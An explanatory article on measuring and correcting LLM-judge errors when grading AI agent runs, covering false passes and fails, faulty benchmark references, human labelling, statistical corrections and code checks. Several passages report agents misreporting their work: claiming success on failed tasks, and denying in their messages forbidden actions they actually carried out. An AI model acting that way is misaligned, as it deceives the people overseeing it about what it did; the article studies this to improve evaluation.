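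### Completed runs that most judges rejected

Wang and colleagues then looked for runs that at least four of the five borrowed methods got wrong when using the same model. GPT-5-mini had 48 such runs, 30 of them false fails. Qwen2.5-VL had 78, but only 7 were false fails. The researchers sorted the errors by cause. Two raters independently sorted a sample of 30 and agreed on 29.

| Cause of the false fail | Example | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-VL | Remedy |
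|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-frame anchoring: the judge relies too much on the last screen | The agent created a subfolder as asked, then left that folder | 12 | 1 | Show earlier screens, and tell the judge that an agent may finish before its last step |
| Unfamiliar success state: the judge expects more than the benchmark does | Asked to "start chatting", the agent opened a new conversation, but the judges wanted a sent message | 9 | 4 | Define the end point in the criteria |
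| Invisible state change: no screen shows the result | The agent added songs to a queue through a menu but never opened the queue | 7 | 1 | Read the queue from the app's data |
| Verification gap: no screen confirms an action such as deleting, posting or switching a setting | The agent edited a profile, but no screenshot shows the account set to private | 2 | 1 | Look up the setting after the run, or answer UNSURE |

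Wang and colleagues suggest more screenshots for the first problem, and the prompt for their simple judge includes the rule about finishing early. The other remedies follow from the descriptions and still need testing.

Some of these cases aren't clear mistakes. "Start chatting" can reasonably mean sending a message, and the judges didn't know how the benchmark defined success. The annotators didn't have a screenshot of the private account, so their label is also based on an inference.

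The false passes had three causes:

- **Surface match** (8 with GPT-5-mini, 17 with Qwen2.5-VL): the screen showed flights for the right route and date, but the agent never identified the cheapest.
- **Partial completion** (5 and 27): the agent typed a note with the right name and text but didn't save it.
- **Constraint violation** (5 and 27): the agent opened a parking lot without checking that it was the nearest.

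A lenient prompt can reduce false fails, but better evidence does so with less of a downside. The rates below are calculated from the published results for judges built on GPT-5-mini.

| Judge | Completed runs it failed | Failed runs it passed |
|---|---|---|
| A3, last screen | 38% | 7% |
| A3, all subgoals | 36% | 6% |
| Simple judge, last screen | 18% | 14% |
| Simple judge, up to 48 screens | 5% | 14% |

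A3's judge and the simple judge both saw the same final screenshot, but A3's also received a text outline of the screen. The simple judge is told not to be too strict or too lenient, and to credit corrected mistakes. Compared with A3's judge, it halved the false fails but doubled the false passes. Adding the earlier screenshots reduced false fails from 18% to 5%, with almost no change in false passes.

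Adding more screenshots eventually stops helping. For the same total number of pixels, the judge was 3 to 4 points less accurate when given 192 small screenshots than when given 48 larger ones.

A3's subgoal judge rejected more successful runs when it required every subgoal on a model-written list. Accepting runs that met at least 80% of the subgoals raised recall from 64% to 77%, but lowered precision from 92% to 86%.

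With GPT-5-mini, voting across the six methods gave 90.0% precision and 93.3% recall when a run needed at least three passes to be accepted. Requiring five passes raised precision to 95.1% but rejected about a third of the completed runs.

### Wrong verdicts in four benchmarks

In the audit by Vaghasiya and colleagues, three experts disagreed with 92 of the 496 official benchmark verdicts, or 18.5%. Two of the benchmarks rely mainly on code to judge results, while LiveMCPBench and MCP-Atlas, which also tests agents that use MCP tools, rely on LLM judges.

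| Benchmark | Evaluator | Runs | Wrong verdicts | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench retail | code compares the database and checks the agent's wording | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | a judge checks which expected claims the answer covers | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| BFCL | code compares the calls and the simulator's state | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | a judge applies a list of key points | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |

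These figures don't show whether code or judges are better in general, because the tasks and agents differ. The agent was Kimi-K2.6 on tau2-bench and MiniMax-M2.7 on the rest. MCP-Atlas's judge also had a lower error rate than BFCL's code. The researchers have some interest in finding faults, since they propose their own evaluator, Tool-Veritas.

The code checks matched states, paths and text too strictly and sometimes relied on a wrong reference. BFCL can also stop a run before the agent has a chance to correct an earlier mistake.

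The judges' criteria changed between evaluations, some judges credited work that the agent hadn't done, and some scored the answer without checking the calls. Changing the criteria can cause false passes if the new list is too loose, or false fails if it is too strict. Vaghasiya and colleagues separate false passes from false fails only for tau2-bench, so the total of 92 can't be divided between the two.

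### When the reference answer is wrong

In one false fail on tau2-bench, a customer wanted to cancel two flight reservations and asked for the total cost of their other upcoming flights. The two remaining reservations cost $402 and $306, so the agent answered $708. The database matched the target and all five expected calls were correct, but the run failed because the final message didn't contain "1628". The audit lists this case under retail, although it involves flights.

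According to the audit, $1,628 includes reservations that the customer had asked to cancel, which would account for the extra $920. More flexible text matching wouldn't help, because $708 isn't another way of writing $1,628. An LLM judge that trusted the reference would also fail the run. To notice the error, the judge has to add up the prices in the tool replies and have permission to question the reference. A prompt can allow this with one more rule:

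```
If the reference contradicts the request, the policy or the
records, write UNSURE and explain the contradiction.
```

Cuadron and colleagues found many more such errors when they reviewed tau-bench's airline and retail tasks. In one retail task, the reference exchanged item 8069050545 for itself. The shop's policy requires a different version of the product, so an agent that made the correct exchange would fail. In one airline task, the reference allowed only a booking without checked bags, although a booking with three free bags was equally valid.

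Vague instructions had a similar effect. The instructions lacked necessary detail in 31 of 50 airline tasks and 53 of 115 retail tasks. For example, a customer might ask to pay with "the credit card" when there were two on file and the benchmark accepted only one.

A wrong reference can also cause a false pass. One airline reference included a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, although the customer hadn't met the policy's conditions. An agent that broke the policy by issuing the certificate would match the reference.

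Cuadron and colleagues estimate that faulty tasks limited scores to about 70% on airline tasks and 92% on retail tasks. When they corrected the references, clarified the instructions and retested three agents, the airline results changed the most.

| Agent | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

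GPT-5 gained 33.6 points and moved from last place to first. Some of that gain came from clearer instructions making the tasks easier, not from removing false fails. If faulty tasks had put about 30% of the points out of reach, repairing them could have added at most about 30 points.

Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* now warns that 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known problems, including wrong answer keys. In tau3-bench, the latest version of the benchmark, Barres and colleagues adopted corrections from outside audits, including Amazon's, so scores from different versions cannot be compared directly.

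Tests written in code can also contradict the task. Terminal-Bench (2026) describes one task that asked for a PostgreSQL query, while its tests expected the output of Spark SQL, a different database language. Version 2.1 changed 28 tasks for this and other reasons, and agents then solved several that none had solved before. Tasks that every strong agent fails are a good place to look for wrong references. If several agents independently give the same supposedly wrong answer, such as $708, a person should recalculate the reference.

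### The same agent with 23 scores

Mo and colleagues' published design for LiveMCPBench gives each task a list of human-verified key points and uses DeepSeek-V3 to judge the runs. Vaghasiya and colleagues audited a different scorer, from the OpenBench software package. For each task, one model call writes new key points from the task text, and a second call, to GPT-4.1-mini by default, judges the run against them. The scorer uses the human-written steps only if the first call fails.

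A new list can change the verdict on an identical run. For example, the shortcut run, which skipped get_order, would pass under a list that requires only a purple shirt in size S but fail under one that also requires the agent to read the order first.

Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the 95 tasks 23 times with the same agent and settings. The agent passed between 55 and 73 tasks per run (57.9% to 76.8%), with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points. If two equally good agents both varied this much and each ran once, a gap of up to about 15 points between their scores would not be unusual.

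This spread combines variation in the evaluator with variation in the agent, which attempted every task again in each rerun. The spread is surprisingly large. If each task independently had a 69% chance of success, the standard deviation would be about 4.7 points, and it would be lower if some tasks were reliably easy and others reliably hard. Either the outcomes of many tasks were close to random, or something such as an unavailable server affected many tasks in the same rerun.

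A developer can separate the sources by saving the runs and scoring them repeatedly, first with fixed criteria and then with new criteria each time. Vaghasiya and colleagues describe this test but didn't carry it out. In the example below, only the 5.4 is a real result.

| Runs | Criteria | What can vary | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| saved | fixed | the verdict | 2.0 points |
| saved | new each time | the criteria and the verdict | 3.5 points |
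| new each time | new each time | the agent, the criteria and the verdict | 5.4 points |

If the sources are independent, their variances (the squared standard deviations) add up. The agent then contributes 5.4² − 3.5² = 16.9, or a standard deviation of 4.1 points. The criteria contribute 3.5² − 2.0² = 8.3, or 2.9 points. In this example, the agent would be the largest source of variation. A real test should use several sets of saved runs and several fixed lists, because a single set may contain unusually many borderline runs.

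A developer can fix the criteria without waiting for this test. Mo and colleagues found that most judge models agreed with people more often with key points written by a model than with key points written by people, though DeepSeek-V3, the best judge, did better with the human-written ones. Model-written criteria can therefore work well, but a developer should generate them once, have a person review them and use the same list for every agent.

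### How often verdicts change on identical input

Wang and colleagues had a simple judge with a fixed prompt score the same 100 saved phone-agent runs three times. The verdict changed on six runs when the judge was GPT-5-mini and on four when it was Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini ran at temperature 0, which makes a model choose the most likely next token, so even that setting doesn't guarantee the same verdict every time.

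Studies of chat answers found the same problem. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two models' answers to 50 prompts ten times, also at temperature 0. It gave the same verdict every time on 40 prompts. On the other ten, about a third of the pairs of verdicts disagreed, yet the same model won overall in all ten runs. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that an identical rerun changed the outcome on 21.2% of prompts, while the total score moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 points. These rates may not apply to agent runs, because choosing the better of two answers is a different task from deciding whether a run succeeded. The second study also deliberately chose two closely matched models.

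Totals are steadier than individual verdicts because changes in opposite directions cancel out, but that doesn't help anyone who relies on the individual verdicts. Suppose a shop updates its support agent, and five tasks that used to pass now fail. Before blaming the update, the shop should have the judge grade the saved runs from both versions again. If the verdicts don't change, it should also rerun the tasks, because the agent's behaviour varies too.

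The judge's self-reported confidence may not identify the unstable verdicts. Wang and colleagues' simple judge reported high confidence for at least 95% of its verdicts with every model, and never reported low confidence.

### Repeatable verdicts can be wrong

The check for "1628" would reject the correct answer of $708 every time. An LLM judge can be just as consistently wrong, as the one in Im's study was. Checking whether verdicts are correct therefore requires comparing them with trustworthy labels, because rerunning the judge only shows how much they depend on chance.

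Taking the majority of several verdicts can correct chance errors, but it makes systematic errors more consistent. The table assumes that the verdicts on a run are independent.

| Chance that one verdict is right | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% |

The last row could describe a run in which the agent created the right folder and then navigated away from it. The judge usually looks only at the last screen. Each extra vote makes the correct verdict less likely, but an earlier screenshot could show whether the agent created the folder.

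## Measuring a judge's errors before relying on it

Comparing a judge's verdicts with trustworthy human labels takes time. If two people each label the same 200 runs at 10.8 minutes per run, they need about 72 hours in total.

1. Collect runs from every agent the judge will assess, on easy and hard tasks, with enough completed and failed runs to measure both kinds of error.
2. Give two people the request, the criteria, the whole run, and the records before and after it, even if the judge will see less.
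3. Have them label each run separately, without seeing the judge's verdict. Record how often they agree, then have them settle their disagreements.
4. Run the judge with the same model, prompt and settings it will have in use.
5. Count the four combinations of label and verdict, separately for each agent.
6. Read every run on which the label and the verdict differ. The judge may be wrong, but so may the label or the reference answer.
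7. Calculate precision, recall and specificity, with a margin of error for each.

Step 6 slightly favours the judge, because labels can only change there to match its verdict. The step also misses runs where the label and the judge are both wrong, so the reviewers should recheck some of the agreements too. If the developer rewrites the judge's prompt after reading the disagreements, they should test the new prompt on fresh runs.

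### Choosing and labelling the runs

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), a study of cooperating agents that bypass intended workflows, checked its judge on one task from each of 50 runs, drawn at random from 400. It used only one task per run because tasks in the same run may share an error. Two of the researchers labelled the tasks from the raw transcripts and settled their differences without looking at the judge's labels. The judge agreed with their final labels on 98% of tasks for what the agent had done, and on 92% for whether a favour was requested or volunteered.

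A random sample of runs may contain very few successes if the agent is weak. One solution is to sample separately from the runs the judge accepted and the runs it rejected. In *CUA-Universe* (2026), which tests agents that operate desktop software, three annotators labelled 30 accepted and 30 rejected runs for each of 16 applications. The researchers then weighted the results by how often the judge accepted runs of each application.

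Weighting can change the recall estimate a lot. Suppose a judge passes 100 of 1,000 runs, and people label 40 of the passes and 40 of the fails. They find that the agent completed the task in 36 of the labelled passes and 2 of the labelled fails. Among the labelled runs, recall is 36 out of 38, or 95%. Scaled up to all 1,000 runs, the 36 passes represent 90 completed runs and the 2 fails represent 45, so recall is about 90 out of 135, or 67%.

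Small details of the labelling process can also inflate agreement. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the labelling form displayed the judge's verdict, which biases annotators towards agreeing with it. Advani avoided this by showing annotators the existing label only after they had chosen their own. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) let annotators mark a subgoal as ambiguous, but counted every such label as agreeing with the judge. Reporting ambiguous cases separately is safer.

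### How far two people agree

Two people can agree often by chance if most runs have the same label. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The coffee-shop study by Zhang and colleagues provides an example. Two annotators looked for defects in 80 conversations.

| | B found a defect | B found none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A found a defect | 8 | 7 | 15 |
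| A found none | 1 | 64 | 65 |
| Total | 9 | 71 | 80 |

The two annotators agreed on 72 of the 80 conversations, or 90%. If each had assigned the same number of defect labels at random, both would have reported a defect in 2% of conversations (15/80 × 9/80) and neither in 72% (65/80 × 71/80). Chance agreement is therefore 74%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.61. With so few defects, the true value could be from 0.33 to 0.83. In seven of the eight disagreements, one annotator had missed a real defect, so a single reviewer would have undercounted defects.

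Similar rates of agreement can produce quite different kappas. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three people judged whether agents had succeeded in 100 runs. Pairs agreed 89.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.78. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people marked which of 17 types of error each run contained. They agreed on 86.8% of these decisions, but kappa was only 0.47, probably because most types of error were absent from most runs. An LLM agreed with them slightly more often (88.0%) than they agreed with each other, but this doesn't show who was right when they differed.

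Even careful labels can be wrong. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rechecked 30 runs that AgentRewardBench counts as successes and considered 8 of them failures. In one, the agent had to find the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot and chose one with a mobile screenshot. This is one expert's opinion of a small sample, but if 8 of every 30 success labels were wrong, a perfect judge would appear to have only 73% recall.

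### Why one accuracy figure misleads

Suppose the shop carefully measures its judge and finds a recall of 90% and a specificity of 80%. The table shows how this judge would score 1,000 runs of a strong agent and 1,000 runs of a weak one.

| | Half of the runs succeed | A tenth of the runs succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Completed runs it passes | 450 of 500 | 90 of 100 |
| Failed runs it passes | 100 of 500 | 180 of 900 |
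| Accuracy | 85% | 81% |
| Precision | 82% | 33% |
| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.40 |

Accuracy falls by only four points, but two out of three of the judge's passes for the weak agent are wrong. A program that marked every run of that agent as a failure would be 90% accurate, which is better than the judge, yet it would miss every success. Its kappa would be 0, which makes the problem visible. But kappa also changes with the share of successes, so, like accuracy, it isn't a fixed property of the judge.

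Recall and specificity don't depend directly on how many runs succeed. They can still change if a new agent's failures are harder to recognise.

### Correcting an observed pass rate

A developer who knows a judge's recall and specificity can estimate the true success rate from its verdicts. The judge passes some completed runs and some failed ones:

observed rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

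Solving this for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.70 passes half of the support agent's runs. The estimated success rate is (0.50 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.20 / 0.50, or 40%. This is consistent with the judge's pass rate: if 40 of 100 runs succeeded, the judge would pass 32 of them and 18 of the 60 failures, for a total of 50.

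The denominator also determines how much a judge shrinks the measured difference between agents. With this judge, agents that complete 40% and 60% of their tasks get pass rates of 50% and 60%, so a 20-point lead becomes a 10-point lead. The judge overrates agents whose true completion rate is below 60% and underrates those above it.

### What 100 labels leave open

Recall and specificity are also estimates, but the formula treats them as known. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that combines the uncertainty in the labels with the uncertainty in the observed pass rate. The first two rows below show this interval for the 40% estimate, assuming the judge passed 500 of 1,000 runs.

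| Method | Human labels | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correction formula | 50 completed and 50 failed runs | 20% to 58% |
| Correction formula | 200 completed and 200 failed runs | 29% to 51% |
| Human labels only | 100 random runs | 30% to 50% |
| Human labels, adjusted by the judge | 100 random runs | 32% to 48% |

With 100 labels, the corrected rate is compatible with both a poor agent and a fairly good one. Judging more runs hardly helps, because most of the uncertainty comes from the labels. Even with an unlimited number of runs, the interval would be 21% to 57%.

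The shop would do better to label 100 random runs and ignore the judge. Lee and colleagues worked out that if recall and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before the correction can beat using the same number of human labels alone, however many runs the judge assesses. None of the seven judges they tested on a set of chat comparisons was good enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier set.

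The last row of the table uses a method called PPI++, which starts with the share of successes among the labelled runs and adjusts it:

estimate = labelled success rate + λ × (judge's pass rate on all runs − its pass rate on the labelled runs)

The weight λ depends on how informative the judge is. It is about 0.48 for the judge in the example and approaches zero for a useless judge, so that only the human labels count. If people find that 40% of the labelled runs succeeded, and the judge passes 54% of the labelled runs but only 50% of all runs, the labelled runs were probably a little easier than the full set. The estimate then drops to 40% + 0.48 × (50% − 54%), or about 38%.

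PPI++ needs labels from a random sample of the runs under evaluation. The correction formula can use older labels with a different share of successes, but only if the judge's recall and specificity have stayed the same.

### When the correction fails

The denominator is zero when recall and specificity add up to 1. Such a judge passes completed and failed runs equally often, so its verdicts contain no information about the true rate. When the sum is just above 1, small errors in the labels produce large errors in the estimate.

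Having too few labels of one kind has a similar effect. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, a judge checked whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For the film catalogue, its error rate on missing items was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. The formula also doesn't help when a system reports no failures, as in the batch where Zhang and colleagues later confirmed 23 defects. It then gives a defect rate of zero or less, whatever the true rate.

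Relying on a judge is riskiest when comparing two models for which its error rates differ. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large grade Gemma 3's and Qwen 2.5's answers to biology exam questions. The judge's recall plus specificity minus 1 was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's.

| Estimate of Gemma's lead | Points | 95% interval |
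|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates made the result worse and its interval misleadingly narrow. Only PPI++ clearly identified the better model, and it exaggerated the lead. Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's recall and specificity for each model, and making weaker claims when these differ between models or when the judge is poor. The judge was grading exam answers, but agents differ at least as much in how they fail, so the shop shouldn't correct one agent's pass rate with error rates measured on another without checking that they apply.

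Researchers often have to assume that a judge's error rates on labelled examples also hold for the data they want to evaluate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 labelled pairs of review comments to correct results for 65,704 pairs. The full set included pairs in which people had written both comments, but the labelled set did not. The researchers call the assumption plausible but untested. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) had a similar gap between its labelled and target sets. The corrected difference between two conditions could be anywhere from −15 to +20 points, so the researchers drew no conclusion from it.

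### Planting errors in correct runs

A developer can also create runs whose labels are known from the start. Mohammadi did this in *trajectory-judge*, a September 2026 test built around the simulated refund desk. A script handles each refund request correctly. A second program copies a correct run, changes one step and replays the calls, so every reply after the change comes from the simulator. This produced 100 correct runs and 300 runs with one error each, 50 for each of six error types.

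A judge that flags 70% of the faulty runs may be detecting the errors, or it may flag 70% of correct runs too. Mohammadi therefore compares each faulty run with the correct run it came from. Paired discrimination is the share of faulty runs that the judge flags minus the share of their correct originals that it flags.

The table lists results by error type for two judges built on Qwen2.5, one that saw only the request and the final reply and one that checked each step of the run. Each cell gives the share of faulty runs flagged, then paired discrimination in points.

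| Planted error | Reply changes? | Judge sees only the reply | Judge checks each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked up the order again instead of the refund policy | no | 34%, 0 | 100%, +100 |
| Invented an item number | no | 34%, 0 | 100%, +100 |
| Skipped the eligibility check | no | 74%, 0 | 100%, +100 |
| Refunded the wrong amount | no | 76%, 0 | 100%, +100 |
| Stopped before finishing | yes | 100%, +66 | 96%, +96 |
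| Added an invented promise | yes | 50%, +16 | 18%, +18 |

The first judge seemed to catch between 34% and 76% of errors it could not see. It flagged those runs because it rated the reply as bad, and it flagged the correct originals too. Among correct runs, it flagged 23 of the 34 that ended in a refund, but none of the 50 in which the agent refused a refund because the order was too old, non-refundable or someone else's. Skipped checks and wrong amounts occurred only in refund cases, so the judge seemed better at detecting them.

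A smaller judge, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, flagged 99% of the faulty runs but also all 100 correct ones. Its F1 score for finding errors was still 0.85 because three quarters of the runs were faulty, although its paired discrimination was about zero.

Paired discrimination is the share of faulty runs the judge flags minus the share of correct runs it flags. The first share is the judge's specificity, and the second is 1 minus its recall. The difference is therefore recall + specificity − 1, the denominator of the correction formula, measured here on matched runs.

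The step-checking judge flagged none of the 100 correct runs, but its true rate of false fails could still be as high as 3.6%. In a service where only 5% of runs are faulty, that rate would mean that only 55% of the runs it flags are faulty, compared with 100% if it never flagged a correct run.

Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. Mohammadi had a real agent handle 60 requests, and a rule-based program flagged 13 of the runs, all because the agent stopped too early. In a later rerun, the step-checking judge caught 6 of these 13, compared with 44 of the 50 planted early stops. The agent's own failures often ended with a reply that sounded like a resolution, while the planted ones never did.

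For the shop, planting an error means taking a verified exchange, changing size S to M in the exchange_item call, and replaying it on a fresh copy of the database. If the judge passes both the original and the altered run, or fails both, it isn't checking the size. A few dozen such pairs are a quick test of a new prompt, but they can't replace labels on real runs.

### Why published figures conflict

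Some studies, such as Advani's on false success, find that judges perform close to chance, while others report near-perfect agreement with people. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports 97.0% agreement and a kappa of 0.94.

iPrefBench contains 130 phone tasks that leave out details, such as "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow". The agent has to infer the restaurant from the user's past activity and ask for the time and the number of guests. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, gets much more help. It sees every action and screenshot, the user's real preferences, and the details that the agent should have asked for. It then applies about five criteria per task, such as whether the reservation is for the right number of people, and must follow their literal wording. A run succeeds only if it meets all of them.

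Much of the difference from the near-chance results comes from what the judges could see and had to decide. Most of Advani's prompts asked whether the agent had completed the task but didn't specify the expected result. In iPrefBench, the judge mostly compares visible details with known answers. Agreement tends to be lower for vaguer questions. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, judges agreed with people less on how well an agent had worked than on whether it had succeeded, in all three settings tested.

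The judge's measured accuracy also depends heavily on the mix of runs in the sample. Advani selected failures in which the agent claimed success, whereas an ordinary sample also contains runs that fail in obvious ways. For example, a judge that is right on 99% of obvious cases and 50% of deceptive ones would have an accuracy of 97% if 4% of the sample were deceptive, but about 75% if half were.

The labels also differ. Advani relied on tau2-bench's scores, which are sometimes wrong. Ning and colleagues used human labels for 100 runs, but only one of their two annotators labelled each run, so their validation can't measure how often two people would have agreed. With 100 runs, the judge's true agreement with the human labels could be anywhere from about 92% to 99%, and the published figure doesn't separate false passes from false fails.

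Phone tasks aren't always this easy to judge. *iOSWorld* (2026), whose simulator iPrefBench builds on, reports 89% agreement and a kappa of 0.77 for its own tasks and judge. When choosing a judge, a study with similar tasks, evidence and criteria is a better guide than one with a high score. Even then, the margin of error may be wide. The default judge in *MM-ToolSandBox* passed 2 of 56 failed runs, which is compatible with a true false-pass rate from 1% to 12%.

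### Testing on new tasks

A judge's error rates can change with the task. The catalogue judge in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* was wrong about 2% of films, 8% of businesses on Yelp and 22% of products on Amazon, so an average of the three wouldn't describe any of them well.

To test for this, a developer can choose the prompt and model using some kinds of task and measure the judge's errors on another kind, as Wang and colleagues did with whole benchmarks. The shop might develop its judge on exchanges and refunds, then test it on address changes. It should keep all the address changes for testing, since a random split would put some of them in the development set too.

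A software update can have a similar effect to a new task. When Mohammadi reran the reply-only judge with the same model and prompt on a newer version of the software that serves the model, 289 of its 400 verdicts stayed the same, compared with 392 for the step-checking judge. The labelled runs are therefore worth saving so that the developer can repeat the measurement after every update.

### Testing for leniency towards the judge's own family

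A judge may favour agents built on its own model or a related one. Comparing average scores can't detect this, because those agents may really be better, or so much worse that the favouritism doesn't show. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) measured the bias by comparing how different judges ranked the same answers to medical questions. Qwen's answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments, yet Qwen ranked them higher than the other judges did. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias.

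The developer can compare false passes on agent runs in the same way. Suppose the shop has labelled failed runs from two agents, one of which uses the same model family as the judge.

| | Failed runs by the related agent | Failed runs by the other agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's judge passes | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| An outside judge passes | 22% | 18% | 4 points |

The outside judge also passes more of the related agent's failures, so they are somewhat harder to recognise. That explains 4 of the 10 points, and the remaining 6 suggest leniency. The shop should make the same comparison for completed runs, because a judge can also favour an agent by rejecting fewer of its successes. Wang and colleagues applied this kind of test to two judges of phone agents and found no systematic leniency.

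*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) measures a judge's bias toward its own model separately from its bias toward related models. Separating the two also helps because a judge may have one bias without the other.

High agreement between two judges doesn't rule out this bias. Ning and colleagues rejudged all their runs with Gemini 3.7 Flash, which agreed with Claude Sonnet 5 on 96.4% of task verdicts. Seven agents attempted 130 tasks each, so the judges disagreed on about 33 runs. In the unlikely worst case, all 33 were runs by the two Claude agents that Claude Sonnet 5 passed and Gemini failed, which would raise those agents' combined success rate by almost 13 points. Breaking down the disagreements by agent would show whether Claude Sonnet 5 was more lenient than Gemini toward the Claude agents in particular.

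## Combining the judge with code checks and human review

A developer can reduce a judge's errors by giving it fewer decisions to make. Code can check whether order 4420 now contains a purple shirt in size S, so the judge only needs to decide what code can't, such as whether the customer agreed to pay the price difference.

### An order of work

The shop can evaluate each run in four steps.

1. A program finds out how the run ended. If a network fault stopped it, the shop follows its rules for interrupted runs.
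2. Code checks compare the shop's records before and after the run. They fail the run if a required change is missing or the agent made a forbidden one.
3. The judge marks the remaining criteria MET, NOT MET or UNSURE, and quotes the call, reply or message that decides each one.
4. A person decides the runs that are still in doubt and reviews a random sample of the others.

| Run | Code checks | Judge | Result |
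|---|---|---|---|
| The connection failed before the first call | not run | not called | rerun |
| The agent exchanged the shirt for size M | wrong size | not called | fail |
| The agent wrote "exchanged" but changed nothing | required change missing | not called | fail |
| The agent also cancelled another order | forbidden change | not called | fail |
| The agent made the right exchange, but the customer had refused to pay the extra $4 | passed | consent NOT MET | fail |
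| The agent returned the shirt and ordered a purple one | unlisted writes | UNSURE whether the shop allows this | a person decides |
| The agent made the right exchange, and the customer had agreed to the price | passed | all MET | pass |

Several recent benchmarks use parts of this order. *ToolTurns* (2026), which tests agents in long conversations, calls its judge only after a program has checked for placeholders. *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents as colleagues in a simulated organization, discards a run if the scripted events didn't occur as planned. Its judge then marks each check as pass, fail or undecidable, and a run with an undecidable check gets no score. A program also looks up every quote the judge gives as evidence. A missing quote counts against the judge but doesn't change the verdict. The shop could be stricter and send a pass to a person for review if its quote is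 missing.

Code checks need tests of their own. For each task, CoworkerBench runs a correct solution, which must pass every check, and about seven deliberately wrong ones. In these tests, 92.8% of the checks rejected at least one wrong solution, and the rest rejected none. *AgentTrustCI* (2026), a test tool for agents written in Java, counts a test as passed when a bad run is correctly rejected. The shop can use the size M run in the same way to notice when a software update makes a check too lenient.

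The grader should also report mistakes in the checks separately from mistakes by the agent. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer service in regulated industries, has 53 hard rules, such as one requiring the agent to submit the same details the customer confirmed. If a task refers to a rule that doesn't exist, the grader reports an error instead of failing the agent.

Forbidden changes especially need a code check because the agent may deny having made them. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested agents on banking conduct rules and found violations in 287 runs. In 26% of these, two judges agreed that the agent's message denied the action it had carried out. Anyone who read only the messages would have counted those runs as correct refusals.

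### Code and judges miss different errors

In Ghafouri's study of medical agents, combining a program with judges caught more errors than using either alone. The program, which had rules but no reference answers, caught 71% of the 416 planted errors. A majority of the six judges caught 87%. Flagging a run when either the program or the majority found an error caught 97%.

| Planted error | Caught by the program | Caught by a majority of judges |
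|---|---|---|
| skipped a required laboratory check | 100% | 95% |
| ordered or withheld treatment against the laboratory result | 100% | 85% |
| reported an order that was never sent | 100% | 90% |
| misreported a value from the patient's record | 70% | 35% |
| wrong unit, same number | 30% | 100% |
| valid code for the wrong test, drug or referral | 0% | 100% |

The program had no rule for codes, but it caught every missing laboratory check. The judges did worst on misreported values, even though they had the record. Ghafouri read 40 explanations for "safe" verdicts and found nine that acknowledged the contradiction with the record. Using a program to derive the verdict from separate marks, as in the shop's prompt, makes this kind of error less likely.

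Failing a run on any objection also combines the false fails of the judge and the program. The study can't show how many the program would add, because Ghafouri used the same program to select the correct runs. A shop should therefore measure the false fails of the whole procedure, not only the judge's.

### State checks that the judge can't override

Tool-Veritas, which Vaghasiya and colleagues built after auditing four benchmarks, checks facts with code before using an LLM judge, and the judge can't override a failed check. Each task has a list of required conditions on the environment, such as "the calendar contains this event". After each turn, a program scores each condition 1 or 0 and multiplies the scores, so a single unmet condition makes the product 0. The judge then assesses only what the conditions can't express, such as whether the agent's confirmation was adequate, and can fail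 a run even if it met all the conditions.

The researchers ran six models on 70 tasks each and compared the verdicts with those of experts. The verdicts matched on 401 of the 420 runs, or 95.5%. The other 19 runs were all marked as failed when the experts had passed them.

| Agent | Met all state conditions | Passed by Tool-Veritas | Passed by experts | False fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 66 | 66 | 66 | 0 |
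| GLM-5 | 63 | 62 | 64 | 2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 61 | 61 | 64 | 3 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 62 | 62 | 66 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58 | 58 | 64 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 37 | 41 | 4 |
| Total | 348 | 346 | 365 | 19 |

The judge changed the result of only two runs, so these figures mostly measure the code checks. At least 17 of the 19 false fails must have come from the state conditions.

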